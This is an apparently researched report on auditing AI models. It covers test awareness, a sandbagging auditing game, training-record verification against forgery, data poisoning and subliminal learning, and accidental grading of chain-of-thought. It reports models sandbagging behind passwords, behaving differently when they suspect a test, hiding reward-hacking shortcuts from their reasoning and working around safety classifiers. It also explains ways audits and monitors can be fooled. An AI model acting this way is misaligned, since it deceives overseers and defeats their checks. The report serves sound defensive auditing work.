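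How often a model says it is being tested is an imperfect measure of how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. Counts can also be too low, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

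### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can know that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave the same whether or not it is being tested. A model can also recognise a test and still fail it. In many of the alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, o3's misaligned actions stayed common or increased as metagaming became more frequent. Sometimes o3 correctly identified an alignment test but wrongly concluded that the grader wanted it to obey harmful instructions.

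An auditor therefore has to measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's answers, and comparing transcripts with and without it is not enough. Suppose the insurer's chatbot shows that it suspects a test in 800 of 1,000 tests and gives bad answers in 8 of them, or 1 percent. In the other 200, it gives 10 bad answers, or 5 percent. The overall rate is 1.8 percent, but if real customers never make the chatbot suspect a test, 5 percent looks like a better forecast. That forecast may also be wrong, because the 200 tests may have covered harder subjects. To find out whether awareness or difficulty explains the gap, the auditor has to run the same tests while varying the chatbot's awareness.

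Researchers with white-box access can try to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity as it works. Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but had limited effects on other evaluations.

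The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to help real users with misuse than the ordinary tests suggested. Anthropic also offered a more innocent explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. Suppressing that thought would then weaken a safeguard that also works with real users. thezvi objected that this should not be hard to test.

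Steering o3 gave confusing results. It made the model's actions more aligned on some tests and less aligned on others, and in some cases steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concluded that "test versus deployment" was the wrong distinction to steer along, at least for this model.

Raising a model's awareness that it is being tested is easier, because the tester can tell it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task on which they could cheat, with and without an opening sentence in the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

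peralice describes these results as tentative, and few audits would announce themselves so plainly. But they suggest that two consecutive versions of a model can respond to the same cue very differently, so an auditor shouldn't assume that an earlier version's result still holds. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models in peralice's wider set of traps, yet still exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task. Its good record may partly reflect how recognisable the traps were.

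### The auditing game for sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. An auditor checking whether a developer kept a promise not to train a model in some skill, such as hacking, would be misled by a model that hid the skill. The most thorough public trial of ways to detect this is an auditing game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how a red team of three or four people prepared five models for a blue team of the same size to examine. Two of the models sandbagged unless a hidden password appeared in the prompt:

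- **Cedar** performed like a weaker model on many kinds of task.
- **Oak** underperformed only on hacking challenges.

The other three were honest but had features meant to confuse the blue team. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

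The rules barred the blue team from identifying the original model behind each of the five, because they could then have compared its scores with the original's. They could compare the five only with a weaker model they knew was honest. To win, they had to give both sandbagging models at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50 percent. They spent up to 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, then up to 80 more when they could.

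| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team had judged only one model, Oak, correctly, and they recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. The team's probabilities are probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confidence, but they had still accused every honest model.

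Many of these errors came from reading transcripts. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 percent on a science exam as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance. Yew was a copy of the model the blue team used as their honest reference, but they found it suspicious when it repeated failed commands because they had expected a larger model to do better.

Prompts were no more reliable. The blue team tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that only a sandbagging model would improve sharply. Honest models often improved as much or more, and different models responded to different prompts. Questioning the models and sampling users' messages, which had helped in the hidden-objective game, also gave no useful evidence.

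White-box tools did somewhat better. The team trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tasks, but double negatives also produced high readings in Baobab and Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Taylor and colleagues tried other white-box methods after the game and found no strong evidence that any of them would have changed the result.

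The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a task and then test it again on that task. Cedar's scores rose steeply, which exposed its deliberate underperformance. The blue team ran out of time to try this on hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks had revealed nothing, so the blue team had wrongly become less suspicious of it.

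The method also raised false alarms. One example improved Baobab's science score by 10 points, and the honest reference model gained as much on a set of reasoning problems. The size of an improvement doesn't reliably show how much a model was hiding, because the password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to prove.

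One game with one blue team can't establish detection rates. The red team had also trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that had to plan its own underperformance might leave more evidence, or might resist attempts to draw out its abilities. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models and had no false positives.

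### Why holding the base model helps

The insurer's auditor can compare the fine-tuned chatbot with its base model, which the rules of the game did not allow. Suppose the base model answers 70 percent of 400 general reasoning questions correctly and the chatbot answers 55 percent of another 400 from the same source. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times. The auditor can therefore tell that the chatbot performs worse without finding anything odd in the transcripts.

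The lower score may still have a harmless cause, because fine-tuning on one subject can weaken a model at others. Baobab and Maple had each lost about ten points on the hacking challenges through harmless training, so the red team left those combinations out of the game. Control copies trained only on the agreed data, like those used to trace an odd behaviour to its cause, can help check for this. The agreed training explains the loss if the copies also score about 55 percent, but not if they score about 70.

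The auditor can then train the chatbot and one of the copies on the same single correct solution. If the chatbot's score rose from 55 to 70 and the copy's barely changed, that would suggest the ability was still there. It would not show that anybody meant to hide it, because careless safety training could also have suppressed it.

Comparing a chatbot with its base model can't reveal an ability that the developer added and then hid, because the base model never had it. If the developer taught the chatbot to write malware and trained it to fail malware tests, both models would fail. Evaluating the newest commercial models is usually even harder, because there may be no public base model to compare them with.

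### Tests built from real usage

Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. They cut a conversation off partway, have the model under test write the next reply, and grade that reply. The insurer could supply conversations from its own service, with personal details removed. For most other products, only the developer has the logs, so an outside auditor needs the developer's cooperation and a legal basis for using customers' messages.

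The auditor can also check whether the tests are realistic by comparing them with real traffic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. If the insurer's chatbot wrote about graders in 5 percent of test turns but only 0.03 percent of real ones, the tests would still look artificial to it. The auditor would need the model's written reasoning to make this comparison, and a low rate would not rule out awareness that the model doesn't write down.

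Realistic tests also become less reliable with use. If a developer turns each failure it catches into a test and keeps improving the model's score, the model may learn to pass those tests without behaving better elsewhere. OpenAI has become much more cautious about overfitting to tests built from production traffic, though it still considers such tests worth running. The insurer's auditor should withhold some test conversations from the developer and replace them regularly.

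### Unannounced tests and monitoring

An auditor can also test without warning by opening ordinary customer accounts and spreading questions over several weeks. This needs only black-box access and costs little, though the contract should permit it. The developer will find it much harder to make special arrangements for the audit, because it doesn't know which customers to treat differently. However, the model may still recognise an unnatural question.

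Testers who don't tell the developer about a test may also lose evidence, because ordinary accounts may not show the model's full reasoning. METR (2026) could see the model's reasoning when it evaluated Mythos 5.1 before release, but Anthropic had arranged the access, which lasted ten business days. METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

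Monitoring after deployment avoids artificial questions because it examines the model's conversations with real users. It requires access to logs, automated classifiers and people to review the conversations the classifiers flag, and it may find a problem only after it has harmed users. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a monitor that recognises every failure must check about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

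Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and found no sandbagging. This is better evidence about real use than a staged test, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a monitor may miss subtle underperformance. The monitoring also doesn't cover conversations that nobody logs. A model that behaves well only when it expects monitoring could misbehave with customers whose privacy settings prevent monitoring.

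### Further training

Fine-tuning a model to draw out hidden abilities requires its weights or a fine-tuning service, and at least one correct solution for each kind of task. Correct solutions are easy to get for exam questions. For open-ended work such as research, there may be nobody who can write a reliable one, and examples written by another model can disrupt the way a reasoning model works. The auditor could instead use reinforcement learning to reward good attempts, but this fails if the model never makes one. Both methods show what the model can be made to do rather than how the deployed version behaves.

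A developer could also try to train a model not to use the cues that distinguish tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro tried this in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) on two open models with three kinds of deliberately built failure, including insecure code that appeared only after a trigger. The training reduced the failures without measurably harming useful performance. But in some cases the cue could still be read from the model's internal activity after the bad behaviour had stopped, and in others the behaviour returned when the training pressure increased.

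Only someone who can train the deployed model can apply this remedy. In the insurance case, the agreement also doesn't allow this training step, so the developer would need the insurer's consent first.

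## What training records, data inspection and access to weights add

Most of the claims that behavioural testing cannot settle are about what a developer did not do, such as adding extra examples, running another round of training or changing the agreed settings. An auditor can test these claims more directly with the training record, which contains the data order, settings, random seeds and checkpoints of a run. The auditor repeats parts of the training and checks that they lead to the weights the developer saved. This works only if the developer can't easily forge the record, and records in the first scheme of this kind turned out to be forgeable.

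### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model itself and had not stolen it. In their scheme, the developer keeps a record during training and a checker later repeats some of the work:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also logs the settings, the examples used in each step and a hash of those examples. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash.
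2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the checker can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. After that, it can't quietly rewrite the record.
3. The checker examines the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, a statistical test compares them with the distribution the developer named. If they come from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
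4. The checker loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps on the logged examples and measures the distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint. If the distance exceeds a set tolerance, the record fails.

The tolerance is necessary because reruns rarely match exactly, and the differences build up. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data order. The repeat ended up 95.5 percent as far from the original as a separately trained model would have been. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.1 percent. Checkers therefore have to compare short segments instead of the finished models. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass over the data kept the error well below the distance between unrelated models.

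If the developer in the insurance example makes three passes over the 10,000 examples in batches of 16, training takes 1,875 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 25 steps divides the training into 75 segments. If the model has 8 billion weights stored at 16-bit precision, each checkpoint takes up 16 gigabytes and the whole record about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Jia and colleagues save effort by rerunning only the training segments in which the weights changed most, because a forger's shortcuts tend to produce large jumps in the weights. But a developer who knows this rule can predict which segments will go unchecked. An auditor looking for a small, deliberate addition should therefore choose at least some segments at random, after the developer has handed over the record.

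### How researchers forged a record

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) that it could take less. They filled a record with invented checkpoints and training images altered too slightly for a person to notice, and the record passed the check. The method worked on three image datasets and was faster than honest training even when the forger had slower hardware than the original developer.

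The forgery works only if the checker doesn't already know the training data. In the insurance case, the insurer has its own copy of all 10,000 examples, so altered examples would have the wrong hashes. A customer who supplies the data therefore has a protection that a regulator examining a company's private data lacks.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest setting a tighter tolerance late in training, when honest repeats vary less, but they expect that a forger could adapt. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that the existing attacks are either impossible to reproduce or easy to stop by changing the check's settings, but it also identifies deeper weaknesses in the scheme itself. It concludes that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how optimisation works in deep learning.

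Proof of learning was also designed to guard against a different opponent, a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding forty harmful examples has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to conceal what it did.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince a checker that particular data produced particular weights. The procedure has to withstand every feasible forgery, including ones that take more compute than the training. Choi and colleagues offer tests that catch the known attacks, but do not claim to have met this standard.

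Their main defence prevents the developer from choosing the random numbers used in training. A program hashes every training example, joins the hashes with a short number the developer chooses, and hashes the result. This final hash is the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example produces a new seed and an unrelated order.

A forger therefore can't design examples to steer the weights at a chosen moment, because any change to the examples also changes the weights the model will have when it trains on them. The same defence rules out the forged denials described earlier, in which a developer replaces a disputed example with others that have a similar effect. It also makes it much harder to plant backdoors through the random starting weights. In fine-tuning, the base model supplies the starting weights, so the seed mainly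 determines the order of the examples, which the insurer could calculate itself before training begins.

The checker then has to confirm that the checkpoints match the stated order of the training data. Choi and colleagues do this by measuring memorisation, because a model remembers an example best just after training on it. They define memorisation as the model's average error on examples it has never seen, minus its error on the example being tested. If the average error is 2.5 and the error on the tested example is 2.3, memorisation is 0.2. In an honest record, memorisation of the data used between two checkpoints jumps at the second checkpoint and then slowly fades.

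An invented checkpoint lacks this jump. Choi and colleagues also simulated a developer that reports the first half of one run and the second half of another, to hide the data used in between. The weights moved abnormally far where the two runs were joined, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data.

The test needs about 1 percent of the data. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests take 1.3 percent of the compute used in the original training, not counting any segments the checker repeats. They ran their main experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and confirmed the memory effect in Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The effect was stronger in the larger models but weaker near the end of training.

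### Estimating how much data the developer skipped

Memorisation can also show whether a developer left out some of the agreed data. Planted examples are poor at detecting such omissions. The checker measures how much the model's memorisation of unseen examples changed over a segment of training, and finds the value that 10 percent of those changes fall below. Few of the examples the model trained on should have a change below that value.

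Suppose 1 percent of the segment's data falls below the level in an honest run, compared with 10 percent of unseen data. If the developer skips half the segment's data, the share below the level rises to 5.5 percent (half of 1 percent plus half of 10 percent). Dividing that share by 10 percent gives an upper limit of 55 percent on how much of the data the developer skipped. For the honest run, the limit is 10 percent.

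In trials, this limit consistently differed between honestly reported segments and segments with as little as 5 percent of the data missing. Because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that anything is missing, so the checker would repeat a suspicious segment to make sure. Choi and colleagues caution that the memory tests may need changes for models that train on less data over many passes. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 letters may well be one of these.

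### Finding data that the developer added

The memory test can't detect undisclosed additions to the training data, because the checker can't measure the memorisation of examples it doesn't have. Repeating the training segment can still reveal them. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more text of a similar kind or 5 percent more data in the form of computer code to one of 18 segments. The memory test detected neither addition, but the weights changed more than in neighbouring segments, and repeating the segment without the extra data produced different weights.

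Those additions were large, though. Five percent of a segment was about 25 million tokens, while the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the poisoning experiments totalled roughly 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues state that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also can't detect some very small direct changes to the weights.

The auditor also has to repeat a segment that was altered. Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments, the auditor repeats 300 chosen at random, and repeating an altered segment always exposes the change. If 1 percent of the segments are altered, the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If only one segment is altered, the chance of finding it is 3 percent (300 in 10,000).

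| Altered segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 repeats find one | Repeats needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

If repeating an altered segment reveals the change only half the time, because the change is close to the tolerance, the figure in the first row falls from 95 to 78 percent.

Spot checks are good at catching a developer that cut corners throughout training but poor at catching a small set of poisoned examples. A backdoor can need so few examples that an attacker only has to alter a few segments of the training run. With batches of 16, forty harmful examples fit into three training steps. The committed data order doesn't prevent this, because it scatters only the examples the developer declared.

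The insurer's auditor has an easier job because the run is short. Repeating all 75 segments costs about as much as the original fine-tuning, which is usually modest, and leaves no altered segment unchecked. A change could still be small enough to pass as ordinary hardware noise. The auditor can measure this risk by adding forty examples to a practice run and checking whether a repeat reveals them. Repeating the full pre-training of a leading model would be far too expensive.

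### Faster checks and mathematical proofs

Auditors can also check a run while it is happening. In Proof-of-Training-Steps, a protocol from 2025, the auditor tests whether each step follows the declared data and settings. The test examines how sensitive the model's final layer is to small changes in its input, and each check runs about three times as fast as the training step. The main benefit is that the auditor can stop a run when poisoned data go in. But the auditor has to be involved from the start and needs access to the data and weights.

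A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A developer could prove that running an agreed training program on data with a published hash produced weights with another published hash, without showing the auditor the data or the weights. The proof covers every step, so the auditor doesn't need to sample steps or allow a tolerance that a forger could exploit.

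The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Zhang, Liu and colleagues considered proofs of this general kind as a replacement for proof of learning and judged the approach sound but the overhead overwhelming. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues later reduced the overhead considerably in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). For an image classifier with 10 million weights, their system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images and a fraction of a second to check the proof. At that speed, proving the 1,875 steps of the insurer's fine-tuning would take nearly 20 days, even for a model 800 times smaller than one with 8 billion weights.

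| Method | What it can establish | Models in the experiments | Cost of the check | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | The repeated segments lead from one checkpoint to the next | Small image classifiers | Repeating the chosen segments | The checker, with data and weights |
| Proof of training data | The checkpoints fit the declared data and order, apart from small changes | Language models with up to 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus any repeats | The checker, with data, weights and code |
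| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Each checked step follows the declared procedure | Language models | About a third of a training step per check | The auditor, throughout training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Every step followed the agreed program on the committed data | An image classifier with 10 million weights | Very high for the developer, negligible for the auditor | Nobody with the secrets; the cryptography must hold |

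For a short fine-tuning run on data the client already owns, repeating every segment is currently the most practical choice. A zero-knowledge proof would be more valuable where the developer refuses to show anyone the model's weights, but the models whose weights are kept secret are usually the largest, and such proofs are least feasible for them.

### What a faithful record leaves out

All of these methods check whether the training matched the record. Somebody still has to judge whether the data and settings were acceptable, because an accurate record can describe bad training. For example, the record could accurately list the insurer's own letters as training data even if those letters taught the chatbot to discourage older customers.

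The record also covers only the training that the developer put in it. Choi and colleagues point out that, without rules about where a run begins, a developer could easily produce a false record by presenting the finished weights as the starting point. In the insurance case, the first checkpoint must have the same hash as the named base model. Otherwise, the developer could have trained on harmful examples before the record began.

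The end of the training record needs a similar check. After the last recorded step, a developer could train the model for a few more minutes on forty examples and deploy the result. To rule this out, the auditor has to confirm that the deployed weights have the same hash as the last recorded checkpoint. A single comparison covers only the day of the visit, but a trusted execution environment can provide this evidence continuously.

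The developer might also run two training jobs, one for the auditor and one for customers. Checking the first would not reveal the second, but a hash of the deployed weights would show that they didn't come from the audited job. If the agreement forbids the developer to train another model, for example on the insurer's confidential letters, the record of the audited job can't show whether the developer complied. The auditor would need evidence of how the developer used its computers, such as processor logs, cloud bills or staff interviews.

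### Reading the data

If the training record is trustworthy, the simplest way to check for additions is to compare the hashes of the recorded examples with those of the 10,000 examples named in the agreement. The auditor can treat any example not on the list as a departure, and so would find the forty harmful examples even if they looked innocent.

If the agreement describes the data instead of listing them, as in "customer correspondence with no harmful content", someone has to read the data to check that they fit the description. Automated monitors can help, as they did with the narrow loyalty described earlier. But examples can change a model in ways that no reader could predict from their content.

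In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. The same method also transmitted harmful tendencies.

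The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggested that developers could avoid it by not fine-tuning a model on text from another model with the same base and unknown traits. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) adapts the technique to ordinary instruction data and reports that the attack works across different models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so this precaution may not be enough. Filters failed even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had made the poisoned examples, and having another model paraphrase every example also failed.

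Human-written letters from an insurer's archive would not carry this kind of signal. But many companies now use a model to clean up, translate or extend their data before fine-tuning, and the agreed 10,000 examples might have been processed this way. The auditor should therefore ask which model, if any, was used. If that is unknown, a careful reading of all 10,000 examples is only evidence against the cruder kinds of poisoning.

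### Comparing the model before and after

An auditor who has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one can subtract one set from the other, which quickly answers a few questions about the training method. If the difference is zero, the developer did no fine-tuning. If the agreement says that certain layers stay fixed, the difference in those layers should be exactly zero.

The auditor can also check whether the developer used LoRA as promised, which planted examples can't show. LoRA changes a large table of weights by adding the product of two much thinner tables, so the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning has a low rank. This means that a small number of patterns can reproduce the difference, apart from rounding errors. Full fine-tuning normally produces no such structure, but a developer could imitate it by reducing the rank of the difference afterwards.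 The test is therefore better at detecting mistakes than deception.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that comparing the internal activity of a base model and its fine-tuned version can reveal much more about the fine-tuning than comparing their weights, which doesn't directly produce a list of training examples (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They ran both models on the same random text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and calculated the difference in their internal activity on the first few tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote made it produce text similar in style and subject to the fine-tuning data. An automated investigator given this evidence identified the purpose of the fine-tuning far better than one that could only ask questions.

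The models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion weights and included some trained on false facts and some with emergent misalignment. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a narrow subject, because mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. A developer might mix in ordinary text for unrelated reasons, or to hide what the model was fine-tuned on.

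The strongest trace in the insurer's chatbot would presumably concern insurance. The auditor would learn more by comparing the chatbot with a control copy trained only on the agreed 10,000 examples, because most of the insurance trace would then cancel out, leaving whatever the agreed data can't explain. It is unclear whether forty examples would leave enough of a trace to find this way.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the fine-tuning data and the model from before and after fine-tuning, and asked it how risky the fine-tuning job was. In more than 1,400 audits covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless jobs, the best version of the agent caught 56.2 percent of the attacks while flagging 1 percent of the harmless jobs. It detected some attacks with encoded training data that ordinary content filters missed.

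Suppose that 50 of 1,000 jobs are malicious. The agent would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag about ten others, so roughly three quarters of the jobs it flagged would be malicious. A job that passed would still have a 2.3 percent chance of being malicious, compared with 5 percent before the check. This is better than the behavioural audits earlier in this report, which had no measured false alarm rate, but even an auditor with the data and both models would miss about 22 of the 50 malicious jobs. Repeating the training gives firmer evidence of whether the developer followed the agreement.

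### When a penalty reaches the wrong text

When real training departs from the developer's stated method, the cause is often a mistake. Google's developers try not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so that the reasoning continues to reflect what the model is doing. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

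Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

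Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start and 1,260 at the end, a 26 percent increase. In its reasoning, it would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would see an apparent improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 112 to about 459.

Google already knew about the error when it examined these figures. It had gone back to an existing run with the error to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from only two runs.

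An outsider with only the finished model and its written reasoning could have inferred much less. They might have noticed that the model often took shortcuts without mentioning them. But it already did this about one time in nine at the start of training, and a weaker or differently trained model might do it for other reasons. An auditor with the checkpoints could have seen how the behaviour changed during training, and could have used the comparison run to identify the likely cause. The quickest way to find the error would have been to read the part of the training code that selects the text given to the grader.

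Repeating segments of the training would not have exposed the error. The training followed its code exactly, so rerunning the same code would have produced the same weights, within the tolerance. The code didn't do what the developers intended, and an auditor finds that kind of error by comparing the settings with the agreement. Choi and colleagues' committed seed doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its own examples during training and nobody can hash them in advance.

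### The same error in released models

Similar mistakes have affected released models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had access to written reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for several of them, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI had a policy against this, and found the error after building an automated system to search its current and past training runs. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of written reasoning to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

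OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It let the safety organisation Redwood Research examine a draft of its analysis. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* shows how much an outsider can establish with a developer's cooperation but without its records.

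Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern the error had raised. The reviewer also described a case that the evidence would miss. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the penalty would affect only about one attempt in 67,000 overall. OpenAI's general measure of how informative the reasoning is might not change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

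Whether so little pressure could have that effect depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research found the analysis reasonable if readers trust OpenAI to have reported its evidence fairly, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume it chose what to share in order to persuade. OpenAI had added several missing facts at the reviewer's request, which helped, but the reviewer could not check them against the training data.

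Reinforcement learning produces a useful record for auditors if the developer keeps every attempt, the exact text shown to the grader and the score. With that record, an auditor could have searched the affected attempts for any mention of dangerous goals and checked how the grader scored them. Regrading a sample of the attempts takes far less computation than repeating the training.

### Checking records between states

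Companies object to audits that reveal their data and weights, and governments would object more strongly if the auditor were a rival state. Choi and colleagues say they developed their methods partly for countries that distrust each other's claims about military AI. Their tests require the checker to see everything, but Choi and colleagues suggest running them on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connections. The developer would publish only hashes and supply the data and weights inside the cluster.

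A check based on that idea might go as follows:

1. The developing state publishes the hashes of its training data, code and checkpoints. It arranges the hashes as a tree, so that it can later prove that one file belongs to the set without revealing the others.
2. Experts from both states inspect the cluster and agree on the program it will run.
3. The inspecting state chooses segments at random. It does this after the hashes are public, so the developing state can't prepare only the segments that will face a check.
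4. The developing state loads the files for those segments. The cluster confirms their hashes, repeats the training and reports only whether each segment passed.
5. The developing state keeps or destroys the cluster's storage, so that no secrets leave with the inspectors.

The inspecting state learns little more than the verdict, but both states have reason to distrust the cluster. The developing state may fear that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspecting state may fear that it contains a processor that always reports a pass. The cluster also has to reproduce the original training closely, which may require the developer's own type of hardware. Choi and colleagues propose studying a lighter version in which the developer repeats a chosen segment on its own machines and saves checkpoints at shorter intervals. The checker would then pick one of the shorter segments, and the process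 would continue until a segment was small enough for the checker to repeat.

If a treaty restricted the kinds of data that states could use, the agreed program would also have to classify data that no inspector could read. It would have the same weaknesses as any other data monitor, and inspectors could not check doubtful cases by reading the data themselves.

A state could also leave a forbidden training run out of its records. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes detecting such runs by inspecting chips. Specialised chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would examine a sample of the chips to check that each saved hash matched a declared training run. States would also track sales of these chips so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock.

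The sampling arithmetic is the same for chips as for segments. If a state diverts 1,000 of its 100,000 chips to a secret run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the diverted chips. If it diverts ten, the chance is 3 percent. That may be good enough for a treaty on large pre-training runs, which need thousands of chips. But fine-tuning an existing model on a few hundred harmful examples can be done on a single machine in an afternoon, and inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

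## Writing the audit finding and meeting legal demands

An audit finding often reaches people who never see the tests, such as a company's board or a regulator, so it has to state its own limits. In the insurance example, an auditor with black-box access who finds nothing wrong might be tempted to write:

> We tested the chatbot thoroughly with 3,000 questions and found no problems. The developer trained the model as agreed, and it contains no hidden behaviour.

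The first sentence may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. A sound version, with invented results, might read:

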